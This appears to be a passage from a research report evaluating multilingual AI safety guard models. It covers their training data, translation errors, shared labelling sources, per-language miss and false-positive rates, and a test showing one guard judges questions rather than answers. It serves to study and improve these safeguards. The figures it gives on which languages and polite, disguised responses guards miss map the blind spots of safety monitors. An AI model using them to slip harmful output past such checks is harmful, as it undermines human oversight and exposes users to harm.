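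Translation can also garble a text so that its original label no longer fits. Suppose an English answer lists the steps for breaking into a Wi-Fi network, and the Hindi version loses the name of the software and mixes up the steps. The Hindi version keeps the unsafe label, though nobody could follow its instructions. A guard trained on such examples might learn to treat broken Hindi as a sign of harm, which wouldn't help it recognise a harmful answer in fluent Hindi. Conversely, if a refusal such as "I won't explain how to do this" loses its negation, it becomes a promise to explain but keeps its safe label.

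In other cases the translation is accurate but the harm is specific to another country. A request for a fake Social Security card is still unsafe in Hindi, so the label is right. But people in India are much more likely to ask about a fake Aadhaar card, the Indian identity document, and the guard isn't trained on such requests.

Joshi and colleagues at NVIDIA developed CultureGuard to deal with these problems without human annotators. They started from Aegis 2.0, an English safety dataset with about 30,000 training examples. A language model classified about a quarter of the examples as tied to a particular culture. A second model, Mixtral 8x22B, rewrote those for each target culture while they were still in English. In one example, a fake Social Security card for getting a job became a fake Aadhaar card for getting a SIM card. The team chose Mixtral partly because it does not refuse to edit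 harmful text.

Rewriting can change whether a text is harmful, so four models then voted on a new label for each example, and the team kept only the examples where the vote matched the original label. The team used Google Translate to translate the English examples into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai. The finished dataset, which also includes a set of jailbreaks, has 386,661 examples in nine languages.

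To catch softened translations, the team translated each text back into English. An English guard labelled the original and the back-translation, and the team discarded the example if the labels differed. This check removes the lock question, but it can't catch every error because the guard labels only English text. A phrase that no Hindi speaker would use may still translate back into perfect English, and if the guard misses the harm in the original, it will probably miss it in the back-translation too. Joshi and colleagues also report that some adaptations were superficial and that Mixtral sometimes returned a text unchanged.

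### Qwen3Guard: a vote among related models

Qwen3Guard depends less on existing English datasets. It was trained on 1.19 million samples, about 59% of which are responses. People labelled some of the samples, and language models wrote many of them from Qwen's own safety policy. To stop the guard from relying on surface features, the team paired unsafe prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake".

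Several Qwen models voted on labels for the unlabelled samples, with a small set of human labels as a reference. The safety labels had an F1 above 0.9 on a human-labelled validation set. Qwen reports only this overall figure, so we can't tell whether the vote was equally reliable in Korean and Arabic. Voting works best when the models make different mistakes. If Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-235B both fail to recognise a piece of Thai slang, they will outvote any model that recognises it.

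Later steps used models from the same family. To create the "controversial" label, the team split the data in two and trained two models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half, and any text the pair disagreed on was labelled controversial. The label therefore marks texts whose verdict depends on the balance of safe and unsafe examples in training, not on human disagreement, though people may well disagree about many of the same texts. Finally, the team used Qwen3-32B as a teacher in another round of relabelling to reduce the remaining errors.

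The team translated its data into 15 additional languages with Qwen-MT, the company's own translation model, and checked the results with an automatic judge, a test for mixed languages and some manual review. Qwen says the guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but the training data is concentrated in very few of them. Chinese responses make up 17.64% of all samples and English responses 13.59%, together more than half of the response data. Korean, Indonesian, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai have between 1.35% and 5.77% each. Responses in all other languages combined make up 1.58%.

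That 1.58% is about 18,800 responses, compared with about 210,000 in Chinese. It averages about 177 responses for each of the other 106 languages, but the distribution is probably very uneven, since the team translated into only 15 languages and 11 of those are likely to be among the ones named above. A handful of languages may have a few thousand responses each, and about a hundred may have almost none. Hindi is not among the 13 named languages, so any Hindi responses in Qwen3Guard's training data are part of these 18,800.

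A few builders have avoided translation, but only for training prompts. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, had models write safety data directly in 13 language settings, based on local AI regulations. Five models from different companies labelled each item, and the team kept it only if at least four agreed. Native speakers who labelled a sample agreed with the models' labels 82% of the time. Only the test set includes responses, so the team trained its guard on prompts alone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard trained on synthetic data in 46 languages, with safe and unsafe examples in each so that the guard does not treat a language itself as a warning sign. It judges only prompts, so it can't decide which of two responses is safer.

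### Claimed, trained and tested languages

A claim of 100 or 119 languages usually means that the underlying model was pretrained on text in those languages and that the guard's builders expect safety training to transfer across them. The clearest case is *CREST* (Bansal and Mishra, 2025), a guard built on XLM-R, a small model pretrained on unlabelled text in 100 languages. Bansal and Mishra translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 languages and averaged XLM-R's internal representations of the prompts in each language, which gave one point per language. They clustered these points into eight groups, chose one or two well-resourced languages from each group, and trained the guard on translations of Aegis 2.0 into those languages.

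The 13 training languages are Arabic, Chinese, Czech, English, Filipino, Finnish, German, Hindi, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Tamil and Vietnamese. Languages outside this list, such as Icelandic and Marathi, are supposed to benefit from training on related languages, and there is some evidence that this works. A version trained only on Hindi did about as well on Sindhi as one trained on Sindhi, and only slightly worse on Assamese than one trained on Assamese. CultureGuard also transferred to languages it was not trained on, and most of the gain came from increasing the number of training languages from two to four.

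However, these tests used machine translations of English benchmarks. Good results in Sindhi show that CREST can recognise harmful English text translated into Sindhi, which is easier than recognising harmful text that Sindhi speakers write themselves. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge this limit and note that CREST did comparatively badly on a benchmark of naturally collected cultural data.

Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages, which are English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. Its training data is proprietary, so outsiders can't see how much of it is in each language or who labelled it. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes Llama Guard 4's training data as a mixture of data from two versions of Llama Guard 3 and new multilingual examples, some written by experts and some translated.

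| Guard | Languages claimed | Languages in the training data | Languages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard | 17 | 17 | The same 17, plus a few others such as Ukrainian |
| Qwen3Guard | 119 | 13 named, plus a small remainder | 17 for responses |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | Proprietary | 17 for responses, by Kumar and colleagues |
| CultureGuard | More than 20 | 9 | 20 |
| CREST | 100 | 13 | The 13, another 11 with few resources, and some others |

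These differences matter when someone uses a guard to label preference data. Six of RefusEU's 12 languages (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) are not among the eight that Llama Guard 3 supports. PolyGuard's training data includes Polish and Czech but not the other four. For those four, RefusEU therefore relied on both of its guards to transfer to languages outside their listed ones. The guards may still have done well there, since Slovak, for example, is close to Czech.

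### Guards with the same teachers

Many guards were trained on labels from the same models. Llama Guard 3 helped to label PolyGuard's English data, so PolyGuard-Qwen was trained partly on its judgements. Lenin and colleagues trained their guard on PolyGuardMix, which contains the same labels. CultureGuard's four voting models included PolyGuard-Qwen and Qwen3-235B, and Qwen3-235B also helped to label data for Qwen3Guard. For CultureGuard's jailbreak examples, Joshi and colleagues kept only those on which the majority agreed with Qwen3-235B, which gave that model a veto. CultureGuard and CREST also share a source dataset, Aegis 2.0. Bansal and Mishra describe its English labels as human, but the two guards would still share any mistakes in those labels.

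A simple model shows how much a common teacher could matter. Suppose the teacher calls a share $s$ of unsafe responses safe, and both student guards copy this blind spot completely. On all other unsafe responses, each guard misses a share $e$, independently of the other. Then

$$\text{one guard misses: } s + (1-s)e, \qquad \text{both miss: } s + (1-s)e^2$$

If $s$ is 8% and $e$ is 10%, each guard misses 17.2% of unsafe responses, and 8.9% get past both. That is three times the 3.0% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a third guard with the same teacher would barely help, because the combined miss rate cannot fall below 8%.

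Real guards do not copy their teachers this closely. RefusEU reports clear discrepancies between Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard-Qwen, perhaps because PolyGuard also learned from GPT-4o and from a model that tended to label text as harmful. But two guards can disagree about many texts and still miss the same unsafe ones. Overall agreement doesn't show whether they do, so someone would have to read a sample of the responses that both guards passed.

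Cleaning a dataset with a language model can create a shared blind spot even when the original labels came from many sources. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard trained on 54.1 million samples, by far the largest number here. Most of the samples come from existing public datasets, recast as yes-or-no questions such as "Does this content promote violence?" The same text can appear with many different questions, so there are fewer distinct texts than samples. Lenin and colleagues state how many languages the other guards in their comparison support, but list Shieldstral only as multilingual.

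The Shieldstral team had an open language model check the labels in the public datasets, and removed samples where the model disagreed. This should remove many labelling mistakes, but it also removes correctly labelled samples that the model misunderstands. For example, if a Hindi speaker had marked a slang request for drugs as unsafe and the model judged it safe, the sample would be removed and the guard couldn't learn the slang from it.

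Test sets can come from the same sources as the guards' training data. PolyGuardPrompts, the benchmark used for the 17 languages in several rows of the table, consists of translations of WildGuardMix's test data, and Kumar and colleagues copied its labels from English as they did for the training set. Lenin and colleagues checked that no conversation appears in both PolyGuardMix and PolyGuardPrompts, so a guard can't score well by memorising the answers, though it still can by repeating the labellers' habits. If Llama Guard 3, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B all tend to mark a certain kind of harmless answer as unsafe, a guard trained on their labels will make the same mistake, and the benchmark will count it as correct.

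## How often do guard models err in each language?

Anyone who builds preference pairs needs to know how often a guard mislabels responses, and in which direction. Few guard papers report this by language, and most give only an F1 score for each language.

The most detailed figures come from Lenin and colleagues, who built HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, a small guard (0.8 billion parameters) that scores a chatbot's response token by token as the chatbot writes it. They tested it on the response labels of PolyGuardPrompts, which contains the same 1,709 conversations in each of 17 languages.

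### Miss rates and false-positive rates on PolyGuardPrompts

| Language | Miss rate | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1% |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 85.5% |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 83.1% |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9% |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2% |

Each language has 1,709 responses, of which about 284 are unsafe. The guard misses roughly 13 of these in English, 34 in Thai and 63 in Hindi. With samples of this size, chance could move the Hindi miss rate by about five percentage points either way and the English rate by about two, far too little to explain the gap between them.

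The guard also raises many false alarms in Hindi. It flags about 180 harmless Hindi responses and about 220 harmful ones, so 45% of its Hindi flags are wrong, compared with about 20% in English. The Hindi share is this high, even though the false-positive rate is 12.8%, because the test has five times as many safe responses as unsafe ones.

These figures overstate the guard's accuracy. After training on PolyGuardMix alone, it missed 31.7% of unsafe responses on average and flagged 8.3% of safe ones. The team then used its failures on PolyGuardPrompts as seeds for new training examples, trained a copy of the guard on them, and averaged the weights of the two versions. The miss rate fell to 7.5% and the false-positive rate to 6.1%. Even if the new examples contain no copies of test items, they target the kinds of mistake the guard made on this test. On other text, the miss rate could be much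 closer to 31.7%.

The guard's whole lead over its competitors also comes from the extra training. Its average F1 was 64.9% before the training, slightly below Llama Guard 3's 65.7% on the same labels. Afterwards it was 83.1%, five points above the next-best guard, the four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard.

Results for the company's English guard, HaloGuard 2.0-0.8B, are another reason for caution. It has the same architecture but misses 30.1% of unsafe responses on WildGuardTest, the English dataset behind PolyGuardPrompts. The team had seeded its extra training with failures from six benchmarks, including WildGuardTest. The extra training cut the guard's false-positive rate on WildGuardTest from 14.1% to 4.9% but barely changed its miss rate. The two guards differ in training data and thresholds, so the comparison is rough, but a miss rate of 4.6% in English is clearly not typical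 of guards this small.

It is unclear why Hindi does so badly. Garbled text seems a less likely cause, because human raters gave PolyGuard's Hindi translations the highest average score of any language. The underlying language model may matter more. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested guards, including two with three billion parameters each, on prompts in six languages. Between English and Hindi, the one built on a Llama model lost 2.8 points on one test and 5.8 on another, while the one built on a Qwen model lost 5.7 and 10.5. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly is also built on a Qwen model, though a much smaller one. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because the two guards also had different training data.

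### F1 scores for other guards

Qwen compared its own guards with several others on the same response labels. The last column is the average across Czech, Dutch, German, Hindi, Polish, Portuguese, Swedish and Thai.

| Guard | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Eight others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 79.3% | 79.0% | 79.0% | 76.1% | 76.0% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
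| PolyGuard-Qwen | 77.7% | 71.8% | 70.4% | 70.4% | 73.6% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 74.5% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 70.8% | 65.2% | 44.4% | 58.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 69.7% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 62.8% | 64.0% | 62.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 66.4% | 55.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 46.8% | 52.2% |

Qwen3Guard's scores vary by no more than about three points across the named languages. WildGuard, which was built for English, scores three points lower in Spanish than in English and 30 points lower in Arabic. Llama Guard 4 scores below its predecessor, Llama Guard 3, in every language, and the gap is much wider in Arabic than in English.

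The averages in the last column hide low scores in the languages that a reader might worry about most. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly would average 81% over the same eight languages, only two points below its overall average, even though it scores 64% in Hindi. WildGuard's average of 58.8% may hide even lower scores. If it averages between 65% and 71% in the six European languages, it must average between 22% and 40% in Hindi and Thai.

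F1 also leaves open which kind of error a guard makes. If $u$ is the share of responses that are unsafe, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2u(1-m)}{2u(1-m) + um + (1-u)f}$$

On PolyGuardPrompts, $u$ is 16.6%. An F1 of 78%, about what Qwen3Guard scores, could come from a guard that misses 10% of unsafe responses and flags 8% of safe ones, or equally from one that misses 30% and flags 2%. Qwen doesn't report the two rates by language, so a builder can't tell which pair is closer to the guard's actual error rates in, for example, Korean.

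The low share of unsafe responses also widens the gap between languages. By the formula, if HaloGuard 2.0-Poly's error rates stayed the same on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, its score would rise from 64% to 82% in Hindi and from 87% to 95% in English. The gap would shrink from 23 points to about 14.

Even on the same test, a guard's score varies with who runs it. Zhao and colleagues reran many of these guards on the PolyGuardPrompts responses. PolyGuard-Qwen scored 57%, compared with 74% in the original paper by Kumar and colleagues. Qwen3Guard's 4B version scored 71%, compared with 78% in Qwen's own test, and Llama Guard 3 scored 63%, compared with 66%. Small differences in how teams format the conversation or read the output might explain these gaps. Whatever the cause, a lead of two or three points between guards means little.

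The ranking of guard models also changes from test to test. In the same set of experiments, PolyGuard-Qwen scored 14 points lower than the 4B version of Qwen3Guard on PolyGuardPrompts, but eight points higher (85% to 77%) on the responses in CultureGuard's nine-language test data.

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the test labels. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version of their English guard and judged about two thirds to be genuine. They attributed 19% to wrong benchmark labels and 18% to disagreement over policy, with some overlap. They have an interest in that verdict because they made the guard. But the people who checked PolyGuard's data often disagreed about what was harmful, so a sizeable minority of the "errors" are plausibly open to dispute. A wrong English label also counts against a guard 17 times, once in each language.

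### Responses written in the language itself

Zhao and colleagues based their benchmark, BabelSafe, on regional AI regulations. Unlike PolyGuardPrompts, it contains no translations. It covers Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish.

The team deliberately made its responses difficult to classify. It started from harmful questions disguised as professional or bureaucratic enquiries that used local institutions and turns of phrase. Qwen3-8B, a general model with fairly weak safety training, answered them, and its answers often broke the relevant rule without sounding malicious. The safe responses to the same questions appear to go along with the request and then steer towards something harmless, rather than refusing. GPT-5 also rewrote 1,000 of the unsafe responses into safe ones of similar length, tone and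 structure.

Zhao and colleagues tested 11 existing guards on these responses, with all the languages pooled:

| Guard | Unsafe responses flagged | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 45% | 45% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | 44% | 0% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 24% | 17% |
| CultureGuard (Nemotron, 8B) | 9% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 5% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 3% | 0% |
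| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 3% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 2% | 0% |
| DuoGuard, 1.5B | 2% | 11% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 1% | 0% |

Most of these guards pass nearly every response. The small Llama Guard 3 has the highest recall, but it flags safe responses as often as unsafe ones, so its verdicts don't help distinguish them. Llama Guard 4 and DuoGuard do worse than chance because they flag safe responses more often than unsafe ones. Only gpt-oss-safeguard catches a large share of the unsafe responses without false alarms, but it had the advantage of being the only one of the 11 to receive the text of the relevant rule. The team's own BabelGuard caught 49% of unsafe responses with the rule and 38% without it.

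Qwen3Guard's 98% miss rate does not apply to all harmful text in these languages. BabelSafe's rules come from AI regulations, while most of the guards learned other taxonomies, so some of the "unsafe" responses may break no rule that a given guard was built to enforce. The labels are also debatable. Individual native speakers agreed with them 72.6% of the time, and a majority vote of ten people agreed 82.7% of the time. Most of BabelSafe is also much less clear-cut than steps for breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi. The results are still good reason to be wary of guards' verdicts on polite, borderline answers, which a chat model trained to be polite is quite likely to produce.

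Language seems to affect error rates less than the kind of response does. Zhao and colleagues report F1 by language only for the larger BabelGuard, with scores ranging from 62% in German to 68% in French and Spanish, and 64% in Arabic. By contrast, Qwen3Guard's 4B version catches 2% of unsafe responses on BabelSafe, but its F1 of about 78% on PolyGuardPrompts requires it to catch at least 64% there. The gaps between languages in Qwen's response table are all much smaller than that difference.

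Polish has the best evidence of any single language other than English. For *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska and colleagues had several language models answer questions generated in Polish. Three human annotators then labelled the material, judging each answer without its question. Of the 900 test items, most of which are answers, 700 are unsafe. *PL-Guard* reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for unsafe and safe items. A guard that called everything unsafe would score 44%.

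| Guard | Polish | Polish with typos and other noise |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 84.0% | 75.3% |
| WildGuard | 76.6% | 67.5% |

This is good news for the Polish part of RefusEU, which relied on PolyGuard-Qwen and Llama Guard 3, even though the latter does not officially support Polish. However, the annotators corrected labels that Llama Guard had proposed, which may have tilted the results in its favour. A nine-point drop from noise such as typos and missing accents is also a concern for anyone labelling chat-style text. HerBERT, a small Polish model that the team trained as a guard, reached 93.5%, slightly more than PolyGuard-Qwen, but it had the advantage of training data from the same source as the test.

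The Polish study also casts some doubt on what translated benchmarks measure. When the team machine-translated its test set into English, Llama Guard 3 dropped from 84.0% to 78.6%, and GPT-4o-mini, given only category names as instructions, dropped from 82.6% to 78.7%. Both models presumably work better in English than in Polish, so the most likely cause is the translation, which the team did not check by hand. If translating into English can lower a guard's score by four or five points, translation may also explain some of the gap between English and other languages on PolyGuardPrompts. The drop isn't always this large, though. On responses from WildGuardTest, Llama Guard 3 scored 78.9% in English and 78.4% in a Polish translation.

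Most people write standard Arabic in formal settings and use a regional variety the rest of the time, so a single score for Arabic can't show how a guard handles Egyptian or Moroccan. Abdelnasser and colleagues wrote 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan versions. They had guards judge several chat models' Arabic responses without translating them, and first compared the guards with human labels to choose the best one. Their main results are about the chat models, whose safety in standard Arabic did not predict whether they would become more or less safe in a dialect. The same could be true of guards, so HaloGuard's 7.4% miss rate may not apply to Egyptian data.

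### Evidence from prompts alone

For many languages, guard models have been tested only on prompts or short posts. These tests don't give an error rate for responses, because judging a request is a different and usually easier task. On WildGuardTest, for example, HaloGuard's prompt guard scores an F1 of 95.9%, while its English response guard scores 71.9%. But a guard that fails to recognise harmful questions in Khmer will probably do poorly on harmful answers in Khmer too.

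Shan and Yang (2025), in *SEALGuard*, used Google Translate to translate English prompts into Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Llama Guard 3 caught 58.8% of the unsafe prompts in English and 49.6% in the other nine languages combined. The drop was much larger for OpenAI's moderation tool, from 59.7% to 29.4%. Across all ten languages, Llama Guard 3 caught 41.0% of the unsafe prompts that also used a jailbreak, and OpenAI's tool caught 21.9%.

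The 59% recall in English may be misleadingly low. The unsafe prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset in which people labelled pairs of questions and answers, and some of the questions may be harmless without their answers. A guard would be right to pass those. The drop in recall between languages is more reliable than the absolute level, because the same prompts appear in every language. The published scores imply that the larger Llama Guard 3 flagged only about 1% of safe prompts, but those were ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a general training dataset, which any guard would rarely flag. Shan and Yang's own guard caught 97% of unsafe prompts, but it was tested on held-out data from the same dataset as its training examples.

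The smaller Llama Guard 3 caught 45% of unsafe prompts in English and in the other languages, and its scores imply that it flagged about 45% of the safe ones too, as on BabelSafe. But Chen and colleagues measured a macro-F1 of 72.7% for it on English prompts, which is too high for random flagging. The poor results may come from how two of the three teams ran the model. Before using it, a builder should check that it flags unsafe text more often than safe text.

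Chen and colleagues included Bengali, which has no response figures in any of these studies. They translated two English sets of prompts, OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, with these results in macro-F1:

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation: English | Bengali | ToxicChat: English | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 72.7% | 62.4% | 63.7% | 56.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 79.7% | 74.6% | 71.2% | 66.5% |
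| GuardReasoner, 3B | 74.9% | 70.5% | 84.2% | 73.9% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 75.0% | 72.8% | 75.8% | 70.4% |

All four guards score lower in Bengali than in English, and the smaller Llama Guard drops more than the larger one on both tests. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, drops the most on ToxicChat. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning can widen the gap between languages. GuardReasoner still has the highest Bengali score on that test, so a large drop from English doesn't by itself make a guard a poor choice.

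Kumar and colleagues measured recall on toxic text in Thai and Ukrainian, including Thai tweets. PolyGuard-Qwen caught 46% of the toxic texts in Thai and 65% in Ukrainian, compared with 85% on one English set. It was trained on Thai but not Ukrainian, so training on a language does not guarantee good recall. Llama Guard 3 caught 12% in Thai and 10% in Ukrainian. It caught only 27% to 40% on the English sets, partly because many insults fall outside its categories. Even so, tweets written by Thai speakers seem much harder for these guards than translated conversations.

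### Strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard's error rates also depend on whether its "controversial" label counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Qwen tested both modes on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of short prompts with insults, slurs and other toxic language, and on the PolyGuardPrompts responses. The F1 scores for the largest version were:

| Language | RTP-LX prompts, strict | RTP-LX prompts, loose | PolyGuardPrompts responses, strict | PolyGuardPrompts responses, loose |
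|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1% | 74.8% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| Spanish | 88.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Chinese | 90.6% | 62.4% | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Japanese | 91.3% | 53.9% | 76.9% | 76.6% |
| Arabic | 88.4% | 43.5% | 77.2% | 77.5% |

In strict mode, the guard scores about the same on toxic prompts in all five languages. In loose mode, its score falls by 11.5 points in Spanish and 44.9 in Arabic, apparently because it labels much of the toxic Spanish text "unsafe" but labels a lot of similar Arabic text "controversial". A builder who switches a multilingual project to loose mode would therefore unintentionally relax the standard far more in some languages than in others.

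On the PolyGuardPrompts responses, the choice of mode changes F1 by at most 2.4 points in every language and for every guard size. This is somewhat reassuring, but the labels can still differ between modes. Loose mode can only remove flags, so it may miss more unsafe responses while raising fewer false alarms, and the two effects can cancel out in F1. The choice of mode also matters more on other response tests. On SafeRLHF, an English set of questions and answers, the same guard scores 70.5% in strict mode and 64.2% in loose mode.

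### Languages without a usable figure

These studies report separate miss rates and false-positive rates for responses only in English, Arabic, Hindi and Thai, all from one guard on one translated test. For the other 13 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, they report F1 scores for HaloGuard 2.0-Poly but include miss rates only in group averages. Turkish has its own F1 score from only one guard, 66% on BabelSafe, and otherwise appears only in pooled results.

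None of these studies reports a response error rate for Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian or Latvian, which make up a third of RefusEU's languages. They also report none for Bengali, Burmese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Ukrainian, Vietnamese or any language of sub-Saharan Africa. At least 26 of the 44 languages in MSafeTemp have no reported rate.

Even when a study reports a figure for a language, that figure may not cover the way people write it. No study here reports separate results for Hindi in Latin letters, which is how the question about the neighbour's Wi-Fi is written. Lenin and colleagues warn that their guard only partly covers text that mixes languages, because each of its training examples is in a single language. Kumar and colleagues did test mixed-language prompts, and PolyGuard-Qwen scored an F1 of 85% on them, compared with 88% on the English originals and 83% on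 full translations.

For some languages missing from PolyGuardPrompts, the score on a close relative is a rough guide. HaloGuard 2.0-Poly scores 82% on Czech, which is probably a reasonable estimate for Slovak. Lithuanian and Latvian have no close relative among the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, so a builder who labels answers in them can't estimate how often the guard errs until someone who reads the language checks a sample.

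## Can a guard tell a safe answer from an unsafe one to the same question?

A guard that judges the question instead of the answers gives both answers the same label, so the builder gets no preference pair. Ordinary tests can miss this fault because their harmful questions tend to come with harmful answers. Suppose a test contains 50 harmless questions with safe answers and 50 harmful questions, 40 with unsafe answers and 10 with refusals. A guard that flags every answer to a harmful question catches all 40 unsafe answers and wrongly flags the 10 refusals. Its F1 is 89%, even though it would produce no preference pairs.

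A tester can find the fault only by giving the guard a safe and an unsafe answer to the same question. Lenin and colleagues did this with an early version of HaloGuard 2.0, their English streaming guard. It scores an answer token by token and flags it as soon as the score is high enough.

### The matched-pair test

The test has 332 questions, each with two generated answers. One answer starts harmlessly and becomes harmful partway through, while the other stays safe throughout. None of the questions appear in the training data. The early version, which the team calls the base guard, gave these verdicts:

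| Answers flagged | Pairs | Share | Effect on a preference pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe one | 46 | 13.9% | Kept, with the right answer chosen |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% | Lost |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% | Lost |
| Only the safe one | 0 | 0% | Reversed |

Counted one at a time, the guard flagged 60% of the unsafe answers and 46% of the safe ones.

Lenin and colleagues argue that a guard using the answers would sometimes swap the safe and unsafe labels within a pair, so one that never does must be relying on the question. This argument is weak, since a perfect guard would never swap them either. The guard gave both answers the same verdict in 86% of the pairs, which is stronger evidence. But this could also happen if the guard reacts to words like "hack", because the two answers share much of their vocabulary.

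The timing of the flags makes the question the more likely cause. On the unsafe answers, the guard's median first flag came 40 tokens before the harmful part began. In an intermediate version of the guard, 37% of the false alarms on standard benchmarks came within the first three tokens of the answer. The score at the first token was 0.59 for answers that the guard later flagged wrongly and 0.24 for those it didn't. One token gives almost no information about an answer, so most of that gap must come from the question. In the pairs with no flag at all, the guard may also have missed the harm because it was trained on very few answers that turn harmful after a safe opening.

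Reliance on the question also explains why the guard loses pairs without reversing them. If its score is the sum of one part from the question and one part from the answer, the question adds the same amount to both answers' scores. When it adds a lot, both answers get flagged, and when it adds little, neither does. The verdicts differ only when the threshold falls between the two scores, and then the answers alone determine which score is higher. In this test, the unsafe answer scored higher every time the verdicts differed. A builder would have lost 86% of the pairs, but the remaining 46 would all have been in the right order. With so few pairs, the true share of reversed ones among those kept could still be as high as 6%.

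The lost pairs probably come disproportionately from the most alarming questions, because the guard is most likely to flag both answers to those. Such questions would then be scarce in the finished dataset. Comparing the guard's scores for the two answers instead of its verdicts might recover some of these pairs, because the question's effect on the scores would cancel out. Lenin and colleagues don't report how often the unsafe answer had the higher score.

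### Why the guard judged the question, and how the team repaired it

Of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the base guard's training data, 141,599 (97.8%) were harmful from the first token. Many came from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering at once. A streaming guard learns a label for every token, so for these responses it must learn to label the first token "unsafe" when it has little but the question to go on. This teaches it to guess from the question, which was also a good predictor of the label. If nearly all the unsafe responses came from harmful questions, about 55% of the responses to those questions were unsafe, compared with almost none of the responses to other questions.

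In an early experiment, the team relabelled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding matching unsafe answers. This halved the false-positive rate but lowered recall by 17 points, apparently because the guard had begun to treat whole topics as safe.

The team then built a second training set of 106,043 responses, in which every safe answer has an unsafe counterpart. The two answer the same question in similar words and at similar length, and differ only in whether they give real help with something harmful. About half of the unsafe answers open with a safe passage, such as a caveat or a refusal. The team generated the harmful part separately, so it knows exactly where that part begins.

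Both answers in a matched pair had to come from the same model. In an earlier version they came from different models, and the guard's accuracy on the pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six English benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The team attributes part of this gap to writing style, since the guard could tell the two answers apart by recognising which model had written each. Tests that use pairs from RefusEU or Egida have the same problem, because those pairs also mix models.

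Finally, the team trained a copy of the base guard on the new data and averaged its weights with the original's. Average F1 rose from 72.8% to 83.6%. On XSTest, a set of answers to questions that often sound riskier than they are, the false-positive rate fell from 14.1% to 5.4% and the miss rate from 14.1% to 6.4%.

However, averaging undid part of the repair. In an earlier round, the corrected copy had a recall of 72.6% on harm that began partway through an answer, compared with 47.6% for the averaged guard. The team still preferred the averaged guard because its benchmark F1 was 81.0%, against 76.3% for the corrected copy. Someone labelling preference pairs might reasonably choose the corrected copy instead. Lenin and colleagues give no matched-pair score for the guard they released, so it is unclear how much of the fault remains.

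All of this concerns a streaming guard in English. A streaming guard starts classifying an answer at the first token and can't withdraw a flag. PolyGuard and Llama Guard 3 classify only the complete answer, so they may be less prone to the fault.

The multilingual version, HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, could be more prone to this problem than the English one. Its training data, PolyGuardMix, doesn't mark where harm begins, so training treats an unsafe answer as unsafe from its first token, even if it opens harmlessly. The data's roughly one million responses belong to about 660,000 prompts, so many prompts have several answers, which may help. But these prompts teach the guard to use the answer only if they have both a safe and an unsafe one, and the team doesn't say how many do. It also reports no matched-pair result for this guard.

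### Signs of the same fault in PolyGuard

For guards that judge complete answers, the evidence is indirect. It comes from tests in which many questions sound harmful but many of the answers are safe. Qwen ran several guards on XSTest in English and in a machine translation into Chinese, and on answers to the harmful requests in HarmBench. The F1 scores were:

| Guard | XSTest, English | XSTest, Chinese | HarmBench, English |
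|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 94.7% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B (strict) | 92.7% | 89.4% | 86.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 89.8% | 87.9% | 84.5% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 63.4% | 54.2% | 71.1% |

PolyGuard-Qwen is far behind the others on both tests, but on the other four public English tests of responses it scores within five points of WildGuard, and higher on one. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from a guard that gives too much weight to the question. Half of the answers in the version of HarmBench that Lenin and colleagues use are unsafe, so a guard that flagged every answer would score 66.7%. PolyGuard-Qwen's 71.1% is not much better.

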